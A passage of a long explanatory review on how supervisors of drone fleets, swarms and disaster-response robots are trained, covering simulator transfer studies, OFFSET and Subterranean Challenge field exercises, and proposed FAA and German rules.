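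The differences among the three groups with no extra training were small and could have been due to chance. The results slightly favoured practising everything together, which also took the least simulator time.

The extra practice on the day made the clearest difference. People who had it needed fewer live runs than those who had practised the tasks separately and then together in the simulator. They also had fewer collisions on the first run than the group with the same simulator training but no extra practice. McDermott and colleagues argue from the learning curves that practising the parts was a good method in itself, because it left people free to concentrate on combining them. But the other groups had gone a week without practice, so the benefit may have come largely from refreshing people's memory and getting them used to the new controls.

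The same data give two different transfer ratios. The extra practice took 13.8 minutes and saved 8.8 minutes of live runs, a ratio of 0.64. But only 1.6 of those 13.8 minutes used the robot, and the rest needed only a computer. Counting just the robot's time gives a ratio of about 5.4. Anyone comparing published ratios has to check which minutes the researchers counted.

The experiment had no group that trained only on the real robot, so it can't show whether the simulator helped or by how much, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Passing in the simulator did not guarantee success on the real robot, since ten of the 39 people never reached the live standard. Nine of those ten were women, although women and men had done equally well in the simulator, so an instructor could not have predicted the gap from simulator results alone. The reason for the gap is unclear, because women and men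 did not differ significantly in gaming experience or self-rated sense of direction.

A larger analysis by the same research programme, which combined 22 experiments, supports practising the whole task. When the parts of a task had to be done at the same time, people performed worse if they had practised them separately rather than together. When the parts followed one another, separate practice made no clear difference. A supervisor repairs one drone while others keep reporting detections, and practising the two jobs separately leaves out the choice between them.

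### What flight simulation has shown

Flight training has the most evidence on transfer. In 1992, a US Navy research centre reviewed 247 articles and reports on simulators for pilots and found 26 experiments with enough information to combine. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, 19 of these experiments involved jet pilots, and more than 90% of their comparisons favoured training in both simulator and aircraft over training in the aircraft alone. The result is consistent, but this percentage doesn't show how large the benefit was.

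Simple devices can also help. *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices* (Taylor, Lintern and colleagues, 1997) found that a trainer running on an ordinary computer saved varying amounts of flight time in instrument training. In *Computer-based simulation as an adjunct to Ab initio flight training* (1998), one group of beginners practised on a computer with realistic flight controls and another with only the cursor and function keys. Both groups later flew better than people with no computer training. The realistic controls reduced the workload in the air, but the researchers concluded that such programs help in ways other than teaching the hand skills of flying.

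How instructors use a simulator seems to matter more than how realistic it is. In military flight training, skills have transferred poorly from even very realistic simulators when every trainee went through the same fixed programme, but acceptably from less realistic ones when trainees had to reach a standard before moving on.

Motion is the best-studied example of physical realism, because a moving cockpit is expensive. It can improve how people fly the simulator without making much difference to how they later fly the aircraft. In a pooled analysis of seven studies of aeroplane pilots, the estimated benefit for transfer was 0.16 standard deviations. With an effect that size, the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56% of pilots trained without it, but seven studies are too few to be sure of even this small benefit.

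These findings are encouraging for training drone supervisors, who feel no cockpit motion and can often use the same control screen in training and at work. But the pilots in these studies were mostly learning to handle one aircraft that responded directly to their controls. A supervisor has to predict what autonomous software will do, and decades of flight research offer little guidance on how closely a simulator must reproduce that software.

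### Problems nobody rehearsed

Supervisors can also fail to apply a skill they practised on expected problems to unexpected ones. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but they often know what is coming because the checks they must pass are standardised.

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how surprise affected 18 pilots' responses to three emergencies: a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that when an event surprised them, the pilots responded more slowly and made more mistakes in procedures they were supposed to know.

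Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team didn't report checking whether the pilots were in fact surprised. Their own experiment included such a check. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from stalls in a simulator, repeating the last exercise until they got it right. Each pilot then met an identical new stall twice, in varying order:

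- In the expected version, the researchers announced that the aircraft would stall when it passed a landmark.
- In the surprise version, the pilots thought they were about to test an illusion of movement. The stall came about five seconds before the landmark, while they were looking down to rate how sick they felt.

The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they had practised it in the same session. The researchers had also distracted them, so surprise may not fully explain the difference. The combination of surprise and distraction is realistic for a supervisor, because a drone is quite likely to fail while the supervisor is looking at another one.

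A study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes how surprised or startled people may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. Surprise is a mismatch with what someone expected, while startle is a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots sort spoken numbers into odd and even during simulated flights with events such as a lightning strike or a blank display. Pilots who felt more startled responded to the numbers more slowly, but there was no clear link between surprise and response speed.

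That doesn't contradict the stall experiment, since sorting numbers is a different task from choosing the right procedure. A supervisor in a control room will probably be surprised more often than startled. For example, an icon that stops moving won't startle the supervisor, but they still have to work out what it means.

Varied practice may help simulator training carry over to real operations. In a 2018 experiment, two groups of ten airline pilots each spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-engine aircraft. One group was told before each exercise exactly what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same few failures in blocks. The other group knew only that something would go wrong, and faced the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the side of the aircraft affected. After the first of each pair of exercises, they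 learned what had failed and how to deal with it.

The main test combined the practised problems in a new way. One engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

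Varied practice probably taught the pilots how uneven engine power affects the aircraft, while the other group had learned set responses. But the varied practice didn't make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the airspeed display slowly went wrong, a fault neither group had practised, and the two groups did about equally well.

The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify many of the failures during training, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the worse one.

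This experiment was small, and the test came soon after the practice, in the same simulator. It provides evidence about transfer to new problems but not to real aircraft. Still, the advice is easy to follow. A trainee who repeats the search for the missing hiker will learn that drone 4 loses its link at minute 14. Changing the drone, the time and the cause would force the trainee to look for signs of a lost link, and some runs should have no fault.

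### How quickly do the skills fade?

Most transfer studies test people soon after training, so they provide little evidence about how skills fade. Payne's guide recommends early testing because a delay between simulator and aircraft weakens the effect that researchers want to measure. This is sensible advice for measuring the most a simulator can achieve, but a supervisor may need a drill eight months after learning it, and a ratio measured the next day could greatly overstate the benefit that remains.

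The Army robot experiment suggests that skills learned in a simulator can fade within a week. Everyone had reached 100% accuracy at classifying vehicles in the simulator, but a week later the group averages on the first live run were between 78% and 96%, even among people who eventually passed. The robot's pictures also looked different from the simulator's, so forgetting explains only an unknown part of the drop. The group that reviewed the vehicles on the day of the live run scored highest. Landman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which pilots had substantial difficulty recovering from a stall without a refresher beforehand.

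Burian, Dismukes and Barshi (2003), in *Overview of the Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project*, a NASA talk to airline pilots, noted that crews practise emergency procedures twice a year or less and rarely use them. They were describing airline schedules, not measuring how long the skills last, so this is not evidence that a six-month interval would suit a drone company. The jobs also differ, because airline pilots fly between refreshers, while a fleet supervisor may never touch the controls.

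A company could decide when to schedule refresher training by testing different groups of supervisors one, three and six months after their initial training. Each person should take the test only once, because taking it is itself practice. If nearly everyone handles a lost link after three months but a third fail after six, the refresher should come at three months or soon after.

The test should score the first attempt, because a real emergency allows only one. Suppose a supervisor needed ten runs to learn a drill, and six months later gets it wrong once and then right. The short relearning time suggests that the supervisor kept most of the skill, but they would have failed in a real emergency.

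Different skills probably need refresher training at different intervals. Supervising a busy fleet keeps people practised at routine work, so refresher time is better spent on failures they haven't met since the last course, presented in a form they don't expect.

### Why field tests of supervisors are hard

The evidence that training transfers is much weaker for people who supervise several machines. ASSURE's review found no field studies that resembled the missions planned for drone fleets. The Valkyrie trainees worked in both a simulator and real flight, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can calculate transfer from their results.

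Research on teams that use small drones has also often been limited to simulators. In *Developing Collective Training for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Employment*, Durlach, Priest and colleagues describe an experiment for the US Army in which each person moved a character through a virtual town while exchanging messages and pictures at a simulated command post. Scores rose from the first mission to the third and then levelled off, and practice affected them more than workload did. The results don't show whether people would also do better with a real drone and a real unit.

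A proper field test needs many people. *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of a Flight Training Device (FTD)* (Taylor, Talleur and colleagues, 2005) included a control group that trained only in the aircraft. The simulators appeared to save flight time, but the study had too few pilots to show this convincingly.

Testing whether training carries over takes even more flights when each person supervises a fleet. Suppose simulator training saves 3 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 5 hours between individuals, roughly the spread among the Illinois students. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving, researchers would need about 45 people in each of two groups. If each of those 90 people supervised ten drones in a single test, that would take 900 drone flights, not counting training.

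Conditions also have to be the same for both groups. Wind may ground the drones for one group and not the other, and a software update halfway through the study would change what people are supervising. The failures that matter most are the hardest to study, because no one can responsibly make a drone fall over a street to test whether the supervisor notices. A control group with no simulator training would face its first serious failure with real aircraft.

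Researchers could avoid some of these problems by mixing real and simulated drones. A supervisor might command two real drones and eight virtual ones on the same screen, with researchers introducing faults only in the virtual ones. The military exercise in which the supervisor couldn't tell 30 virtual drones from the physical ones suggests that this is technically possible. Researchers would compare supervisors trained in the simulator with supervisors trained in the ordinary way, giving both groups the same unannounced faults. The test would miss some of what makes real operations difficult, such as knowing that a mistake could hurt someone. But it would include real radio links, weather and ground crews, and would cost much less than flying ten real drones.

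## How are supervisors of drone swarms and automated fleets trained today?

Most people who train for drone work today learn to fly one drone. Ukraine's military drone courses last a few weeks and mainly prepare pilots to fly a single aircraft, often as part of a small crew, rather than to supervise a fleet. In the United States, commercial drone pilots qualify by passing a knowledge test on regulations and basic aviation. The test includes no flying, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2025) in its guide to the government's proposed new rules.

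Single-drone training covers some of what a supervisor needs to know, such as airspace rules, but it gives no practice in choosing between two drones that need help at once. The Valkyrie trainees in Norway, who worked in pairs with up to three drones, got some practice at this.

Large swarms are so new that armies have had no dedicated job of swarm supervisor to train people for. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper by one of the teams in a US swarm programme, noted that no military specialty existed for running swarms. It predicted that the work would fall to people from several existing specialties, including soldiers trained to operate a single drone. So far, the engineers who built large swarms have had the most practice at supervising them.

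### The OFFSET swarm exercises

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested swarms in mock towns through its OFFSET programme. At the sixth and last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person directed 130 physical robots and 30 simulated ones, according to Popular Science. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the two people who took turns at this job for a team led by Raytheon BBN (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

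The supervisor wears a virtual-reality headset and looks down on a model of the town. Before the mission, the team prepares a plan and can try it out in a simulator. During the mission, the supervisor starts each stage of the plan, for example by sending groups of drones to inspect the outsides of buildings. The supervisor can also give extra orders, either choosing the robots or letting the software choose suitable ones nearby. The robots find their own routes, and a drone with a low battery can hand its task to another.

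Both supervisors had helped develop the system, so they knew how its software would behave. They had joined the project four years earlier and spent an average of three to eight hours a week using the control interface. Over two years, that would come to roughly 300 to 800 hours, more than a full-time course of a few weeks could offer. Adams and colleagues mention that many people with little or no training had used the interface with simulated robots without getting motion sickness, but that doesn't show those people could have run a mission.

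The interface works the same way with real and simulated robots, so the team could practise anywhere. When it rained on 11 November, they ran five sessions in a hotel conference room using only simulated robots.

To measure workload, the researchers recorded the supervisor's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The supervisor also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Over 12 sessions, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3%) counted as overload. This share varied between sessions, as four of them show.

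| Session | Conditions | Share of estimates in overload | Average estimated workload | Average self-rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | Simulated robots only, in the conference room | 9.5% | 52 | 22 |
| 16 November, 10:00 | Important visitors watching a launch of 91 physical robots | 7.7% | 50 | 44 |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Strong wind and repeated network failures | 6.1% | 50 | 33 |
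| 18 November, 13:30 | Two supervisors sharing the largest swarm (one measured) | 0% | 42 | 38 |

The number of robots doesn't explain the overload very well. The longest unbroken spell of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, came while the network kept failing and the supervisor was struggling to get orders through to just 30 simulated robots.

On 16 November, the supervisor seems to have worked differently because visitors were watching. Robots often block each other when many launch together, and the supervisor would normally wait for them to clear the jam. This time the supervisor stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving, and the extra orders contributed to overload in the first five minutes. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the novices stepped in too early, but here an expert did so under pressure. This suggests that trainees should also practise waiting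 while someone important wants to see something happen.

The 3% figure is rough. In the conference room session, the algorithm's average workload estimate was the highest of the exercise, but the supervisor's self-rating was the lowest, so at least one of the two measures was probably misleading. The researchers had trained the algorithm on a laboratory task in which people supervised one remotely piloted aircraft. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload they used an average from a model of that task. The supervisor's job is largely looking, so using an average could hide the moments when visual workload was highest. But stress raises the heart rate, so the algorithm probably overestimated physical effort when the supervisor was merely nervous.

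### How much did one person really do?

Other team members helped the supervisor by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and looking after the software that passed orders to the robots. Adams and colleagues also mention a team member who decided which plan and tactics the supervisor should issue, so someone else did some of the planning, the first step in Sheridan's cycle.

The second OFFSET team divided the work more formally, into five roles. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, its swarm commander set the objectives and adapted the plan but did not command the swarm directly. The other roles included a swarm operator, who also recommended tactics, and an engineer responsible for the swarm's health. An army that copied this arrangement would have to train a crew, so it would be misleading to plan staffing around "one person per hundred robots".

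The exercise also left out a hard part of many supervisors' work, which is judging unclear images, such as whether a pale shape is a hiker or a warm rock. DARPA used printed tags to represent people, explosives and other things for the robots to find, because the robots' cameras could read them easily. The head of the Raytheon team told Popular Science that the robots sent back short notifications, never raw pictures. One person could hardly have kept up with a hundred robots if each had sent unclear pictures to judge.

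In the main sessions with a single supervisor, from 14 to 17 November, between 81 and 93 physical robots and at least 30 simulated ones were available, but not all of them were moving at the same time. During the visitors' 35 minutes, the supervisor got 74 different physical robots moving, many of them more than once. The team set out its largest number, 140 physical robots, for the session with two supervisors.

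I still find the result impressive, because the supervisors completed missions even though real robots crashed, lost contact and got in each other's way. But Adams and colleagues studied two experts and measured workload, so an instructor can't use the exercise to estimate how long a newcomer would need to learn the job, or how often the experts missed something important.

One of the supervisors described feeling "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose the robots, because it would assign real and simulated ones to the same task. Once, the supervisor had to pick out only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real ones. If training mixes real and virtual drones and the supervisor can't easily tell them apart, something else has to stop a practice order from launching a real aircraft.

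### Pilots who direct drones from the cockpit

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of them in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave the drone high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The F-22 will be the first aircraft from which Air Force pilots direct these drones in service (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

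An F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to supervise the drone while flying and fighting. In the earlier fan-out example, each drone took up 20% of a person's time. Performance tends to drop when a person is busy more than 70% of the time. If flying the fighter takes up half the pilot's time, the pilot can add only one such drone without exceeding that limit. The pilot could direct two only if each took up half as much time.

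A pilot who can direct two drones in a quiet simulator session may therefore manage none in a fight. Practice has to include the flying, the radio and the enemy, or pilots won't learn to choose between looking after the drone and looking after themselves. In the NASA experiment by Monk and colleagues, pilots with several drones put safety first and did worse on the mission, which suggests that the drone would get less attention in a fight. But none of those pilots was in an aircraft that could come under fire.

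The Air Force is still working out how to use the drones and has an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to do this. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the drones would join Emerald Flag, an exercise where the Air Force could test how they work with crewed aircraft. Instructors can't set a standard course until the Air Force settles which decisions belong to the pilot and which to the drone. The October flight showed that the pilot could give orders and the drone could receive them, but it gave little evidence of how an average squadron pilot would cope.

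Helicopter crews have worked with drones for longer. Western armed forces distinguish five levels of control, which call for quite different training:

- At levels 1 and 2, the crew only receives what the drone sees, first through someone else and then directly.
- Level 3 lets the crew control the drone's camera.
- The crew directs the drone's flight at level 4, and also its takeoff and landing at level 5.

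At the lower levels, the crew mostly has to interpret pictures and communicate with the people on the ground who control the drone. The experiment by Stewart and colleagues, in which soldiers learned to write short, exact reports, applies to these levels. From level 4, the crew supervises a second aircraft and needs to know what that aircraft will do if the link fails. A helicopter with two crew members has an advantage over a single-seat fighter, because one can fly while the other attends to the drone. The two then have to practise handing the job back and forth, since the Valkyrie trainees became confused around this kind of handover.

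### The proposed US rules for drone fleets

Civil drone supervisors in the United States may soon have to meet legal training requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS) of the people responsible for them. The rules would cover deliveries, crop spraying, surveying and other work, generally below 400 feet.

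The FAA's Part 108 rule is not yet final, so any of the requirements below could change. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than a million comments (FAA, 2025). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version had been under government review since 10 July. The legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

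In the proposal, the "flight coordinator" is the person who supervises the drones. The "operations supervisor" is a manager, and the "operator" is usually a company.

| Legal role | What the role involves | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the fleet and answers for the staff's training | FAA permit for lower-risk work, certificate for higher-risk work |
| Operations supervisor | Has final authority over safety and security | Training, experience or expertise, which the company has to check |
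| Flight coordinator | Watches the drones and intervenes if necessary | At least five hours' recent experience with the model of drone |

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* states that neither the operations supervisor nor the flight coordinator would need an FAA pilot certificate. The agency reasons that software will do the flying, so responsibility should move from the individual pilot to the company. Morgan, in *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule*, predicts that drone pilots will need additional certifications, but that contradicts the fact sheet. Morgan runs a drone school, and drone schools would have more training to sell if the prediction were right.

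Flight coordinators wouldn't be allowed to steer by joystick. A passage of the proposal quoted by DroneXL limits them to simple commands, such as changes in speed, altitude and heading. They therefore wouldn't need to practice manual flying, and could spend the time learning what the drone will do when something fails. A manufacturer could also seek approval for a drone that flies without a flight coordinator.

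### Is five hours enough?

The five hours must fall within the previous 12 months. According to Pilot Institute, an online drone school, new coordinators would gain them while supervised by someone already qualified. Morgan's checklist adds general training for all staff on subjects such as weather, airspace, fatigue and decision-making, with a refresher at least every 24 months. Training on each drone model would cover emergencies, the system for avoiding other aircraft and, if the company has permission, flying several drones at once.

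That list is sensible, and a good company could build a thorough course on it, but I doubt the five-hour minimum is enough. The hours depend on the model of drone, and none of these accounts links them to the number of drones a person will supervise. Someone could complete them by watching one drone fly without incident, then become responsible for ten. Bahner and colleagues found that people who had only heard that an automated aid could fail mostly missed its first failure. A flight coordinator with five uneventful hours would be in much the same position.

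A gap of 24 months between refreshers is also long for emergency drills that a coordinator may never have to use in between.

To limit fatigue, the proposal would cap staff working time at 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and require ten hours' continuous rest in every 24 hours and at least one day off a week. These limits suit active work better than boring work. On a quiet day, a coordinator could stop paying attention long before a legal 14-hour shift ends, so a company would need to rotate people through other tasks within the shift.

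### How many drones per person?

The proposed Part 108 would not set a single limit on how many drones a coordinator can supervise. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), an aviation lawyer's guide to the proposal, companies could not assign coordinators more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Manufacturers would have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators in the instructions for each model. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case.

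The words "and emergency conditions" could make a big difference. Suppose a storm hits the five drones in the fan-out example, and each drone now needs 45 seconds of attention instead of 15 after every 60 seconds alone. The fan-out drops to 60/45 + 1, or about 2.3. A company that calculates from the storm would assign two drones instead of the five it would assign based on normal days.

It could also assign five and give the coordinator a fallback, such as ordering all the drones to land when the weather turns bad. The coordinator's most important skill may then be recognising early that the fleet is about to become too much to handle. An instructor could train this by gradually worsening the conditions and scoring when the trainee asks for help or reduces the fleet.

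A manufacturer knows its drone's software better than anyone, so it makes sense to ask it for the ratio of drones to coordinators. But it has a reason to choose a high one, since a drone that needs fewer people is easier to sell. The right ratio also depends on things the manufacturer doesn't control, such as local weather, air traffic and the coordinator's training. The FAA can correct for this in its case-by-case review if it asks to see how real coordinators performed with that many drones.

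Delivery companies have the strongest interest in how many drones one person can supervise. The computer scientist Julie Adams, who led the OFFSET workload study, says in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but that this will require one person to be responsible for many. A permit could allow a delivery company up to 100 drones, and a certificate could allow more. These limits apply to the size of the fleet, not to the number of drones each person can supervise.

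The workload of Wing's delivery pilots hardly changed between 10 and 24 drone sites. These results are among the few public figures from people who supervise drones for a living, but the pilots already knew the job. A new coordinator would presumably start with fewer sites, but the results don't show how many, or when to add more.

### Driverless cars and crewless ships

Germany has taken almost the opposite approach to qualifications. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, who can switch a vehicle off and approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it can't continue by itself. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence for the type of vehicle.

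An engineering degree may help someone work out why a car has stopped, but it gives no practice in deciding which of five stopped cars to deal with first. Requiring a degree also rules out people who might be very good at that, such as experienced traffic controllers. The American proposal requires a little practice and no formal education, while the German rules require a lot of education, but neither tests whether someone can supervise a fleet.

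The main international convention on training seafarers, STCW, was written for people who serve on board, so it doesn't fit well for someone who supervises a crewless ship from an office on land. DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships, has published a competence standard for people who work in remote control centres. Ship's officers bring valuable knowledge to this job, such as how other ships are likely to behave. But they can't feel the ship roll or look out of the window as they could on the bridge, so they have to learn what the sensors leave out.

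### What the programmes measure and publish

OFFSET published far more than most programmes, including the minute when a supervisor became overloaded. But it measured workload, and a test of competence would also need to record which problems the supervisor noticed, how long it took to notice them and whether the response was right.

Part 108 would require companies to keep records of their staff's training, make them available to inspectors, and report flight hours, lost links, loss of control and certain other incidents to the FAA. If a coordinator overlooks a problem that the drone then solves by itself, the oversight might never appear in these reports, although an instructor would want to know about it.

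The records could still be very useful for research. Companies would have to note which staff they had assigned to each flight. If they also recorded how many drones each coordinator was supervising at the time, researchers could compare incidents per flight hour between people with different training and different numbers of drones. They would have to account for companies possibly giving their best people the hardest routes. But if companies agreed to share the data, researchers could study real supervisors across thousands of ordinary flights without deliberately causing a failure over a street.

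## How are supervisors of disaster-response robots trained?

Supervisors of disaster-response robots have to get most of their practice from exercises and simulators. Someone training to supervise rescue robots after an earthquake may wait years for a real one, while a delivery-drone supervisor gets practice from every routine flight. No two disaster sites are alike, and rubble or rock can cut the radio links. The supervisor also answers to an incident commander, who may ask for an update just when a robot needs help.

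### Simulators for earthquakes, minefields and ambulance calls

RenoRescueSim, the search-and-rescue simulator with a screen like StarCraft II's, recreates Reno, Nevada, with collapsed buildings. The trainee uses four drones to look for people, damaged vehicles and fires. The simulator's developers reasoned that a supervisor would need a lot of practice to direct drones, follow a commander's orders and talk to a team in the field all at once.

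*Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models* reports a trial in which 15 students each did three five-minute missions. Depending on the version, they flew one drone directly, sent drones to one waypoint at a time, or set a series of waypoints. After each mission they answered questions about the drones, such as how much battery was left. Their battery estimates improved with practice, but not significantly, and the developers concluded that they had not established a training effect. The clearest result was that students who could use waypoints were less frustrated, which is a finding about the controls rather than training.

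Even a significant improvement would have been weak evidence of how trainees would perform in a disaster. The students worked in a quiet room with no commander and no field team, so they never practised the combination of tasks that the simulator was meant for. The drones also moved in an idealised way. The developers later added realistic flight but left out wind.

Kacprzak's *Training of robots' operators with use of multirobot simulators* describes a simulator from the Institute of Mathematical Machines in Warsaw in which up to ten trainees work at one virtual site, each driving a ground robot with a joystick. In a mine-clearance exercise, for example, they have to find an object, dig it up, put it in a container and take it away. The software scores each task, and the score determines whether a trainee continues or repeats it. Before the shared exercises, trainees take lectures and practise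 alone on a single robot.

Kacprzak's training simulator teaches people to coordinate with each other, which matters at a disaster site where several agencies may bring robots. It doesn't teach them to supervise a team of machines, because each trainee steers only one. An instructor could change that by giving each trainee three self-driving robots. Kacprzak presented the simulator as work in progress and didn't report a trial.

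The third simulator copies a system already in use in western Sweden, where the company Everdrone sends drones that fly themselves to emergencies. The drones have delivered nearly 300 defibrillators, and some now also send live video, mainly for the coordinators who decide whether to send the region's only ambulance helicopter. Edberg and Jonsson (2025) built a simulator of the video system for their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Simulating Drone-Enhanced Emergency Medical Services*. It has three scenarios: a road accident, a fire at an industrial site and a defibrillator delivery. The fire happens at night, so the trainee has to switch to the infrared camera to find the people who have left the building.

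The evaluation consisted of two interviews, one with a coordinator and one with an adviser at Everdrone who had helped shape the scenarios. The coordinator thought the simulator would be most useful for learning the controls. It seemed less suited to practising how to assess a scene, because the simulated people hardly moved, and odd behaviour is one of the main things a coordinator looks for. Recorded video with actors might work better for that.

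Nobody tested whether practice made coordinators faster or more accurate. The simulator also lets coordinators zoom in, which the real system does not, because the regional authority restricts zooming to protect privacy. A coordinator who learned to find casualties by zooming in could not do so in a real emergency.

### Moving between the whole swarm and one camera

Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues, in *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, asked the people who would do the job what supervising a swarm would involve. Three unit commanders and five firefighters from two Swedish fire departments took part in workshops. With a paper map and small plastic cubes, they first showed how they would use a single drone at a forest fire. Then they imagined having a swarm. They expected to work at four levels:

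1. At the level of the whole swarm, the supervisor sends it to an area and keeps an overview of the fire.
2. The supervisor might order a subgroup to light the way for firefighters at night.
3. A single drone might need to scout one spot, perhaps under manual control.
4. The supervisor also uses the cameras and cargo, for example to switch to infrared or drop water on a hot patch.

Bjurling and colleagues point out that research on swarms mostly covers the first two levels. A supervisor who focuses on one drone still has to keep track of the rest, and an experiment in which people never focus on a single drone can't measure how hard that is. The cameras are a special case because the supervisor uses them constantly, whichever level the orders concern.

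An exercise could train these shifts. Suppose the commander asks over the radio whether a barn is empty. The trainee picks one drone, flies it round the barn and switches to infrared. Meanwhile, the fire crosses a road on the far side of the map, where another subgroup is supporting a ground crew. The instructor scores the trainee's answer about the barn and how long they take to notice the fire at the road. HutSim's map editor, which can recreate a real site in minutes, would let a fire service set the exercise in its own district.

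The workshops are a good source of realistic tasks, but they are weak evidence about performance because nobody supervised an actual or simulated swarm. Eight people from two departments may also have overlooked problems that would become obvious in the first real exercise.

### How teams practised for the Subterranean Challenge

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge provides much better evidence of what supervisors do under pressure. In the September 2021 final, eight teams sent robots into an unknown course in a Kentucky cavern to find 40 objects, including mannequins representing survivors. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots. A team scored a point when its supervisor reported the right type of object within five metres of its true position. Each team had an hour and could submit no more than 45 reports, so supervisors could not guess freely.

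CERBERUS, the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, had learned from its early mistakes. In the first two rounds, the supervisor's errors made up a significant share of what went wrong. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) attributes these errors to pressure, controlling robots through several computers, and too little practice in unfamiliar places.

The team then moved all the controls to one computer and practised much more systematically. Every week it ran a short mission somewhere convenient, such as a university basement. At least once a month it ran full mock missions in a mine, cave or underground building, changing the site so that it wouldn't adapt to one place. Over three years this came to 86 days at 15 sites in four countries. In the last year, two people trained as supervisor. Because the team changed both the controls and the practice, we can't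 tell from its victory how much each change contributed.

The MARBLE team from the University of Colorado Boulder, which placed third, rehearsed in a mine, a large university building and a parking garage, partly to get its supervisor used to stress. The two supervisors of the CSIRO team, which tied with CERBERUS on points, each had about 100 hours of experience with the robots.

Simulation played a limited part in training. CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, planned to use four to six robots but could simulate only two in real time, or three at reduced speed. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022), in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, also found that real robots needed different timing and failed in ways the simulation did not include, such as loose cables.

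### What the supervisors did in the scored runs

The CERBERUS supervisor sent the first two walking robots into different parts of the course, then drove a third vehicle to a junction and parked it there as a radio relay. More robots followed. The supervisor let them explore beyond radio range for 5 to 13 minutes at a time before they had to return to range and report their findings. A longer absence lets a robot search further, but if it breaks down out of range, the supervisor may not find out until it is due back. Few of the exercises described so far make trainees choose how long to leave a robot out of contact.

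MARBLE's supervisor took direct control of a robot five times, apart from launches. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives the times:

| Start of takeover | Duration | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | 4 min | Enter a narrow cave corridor | Two finds |
| 21:54 | 10 min | Get through fog in a tunnel | Six finds |
| 35:04 | 24 s | Keep a robot from leaving the course | Precaution |
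| 39:24 | 3 min 20 s | Go down a flight of stairs | Failed because the radio link kept dropping |
| 49:40 | 21 s | Keep a robot from leaving the course | Precaution |

(One table in the paper swaps the numbers of finds for the first two takeovers, but the text and the times of the finds support the version here.)

The takeovers lasted 18 minutes in total, nearly a third of the run. The first two led to eight of the team's 18 finds, so steering was well worth the time. But the supervisor could steer one robot only because the others could work alone. Shortly after the supervisor began the failed attempt on the stairs, another robot slipped on slick rock, fell and never recovered.

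Nobody in the damaged-reactor experiment had to switch from waypoints to joysticks, but MARBLE's supervisor had to take over and steer by hand, using only low-resolution video. A rescue supervisor in the same position needs practice at steering and at deciding when to give one robot ten minutes of undivided attention.

### Where the supervisor became the bottleneck

A larger fleet covers more territory and sends more reports, but one person still has to read them all. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), an earlier account of MARBLE's work, notes that the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew. CoSTAR's *NeBula* (2021) likewise describes the lone supervisor as a bottleneck, even when the radio link works. For this reason, MARBLE limited itself to four robots in the final.

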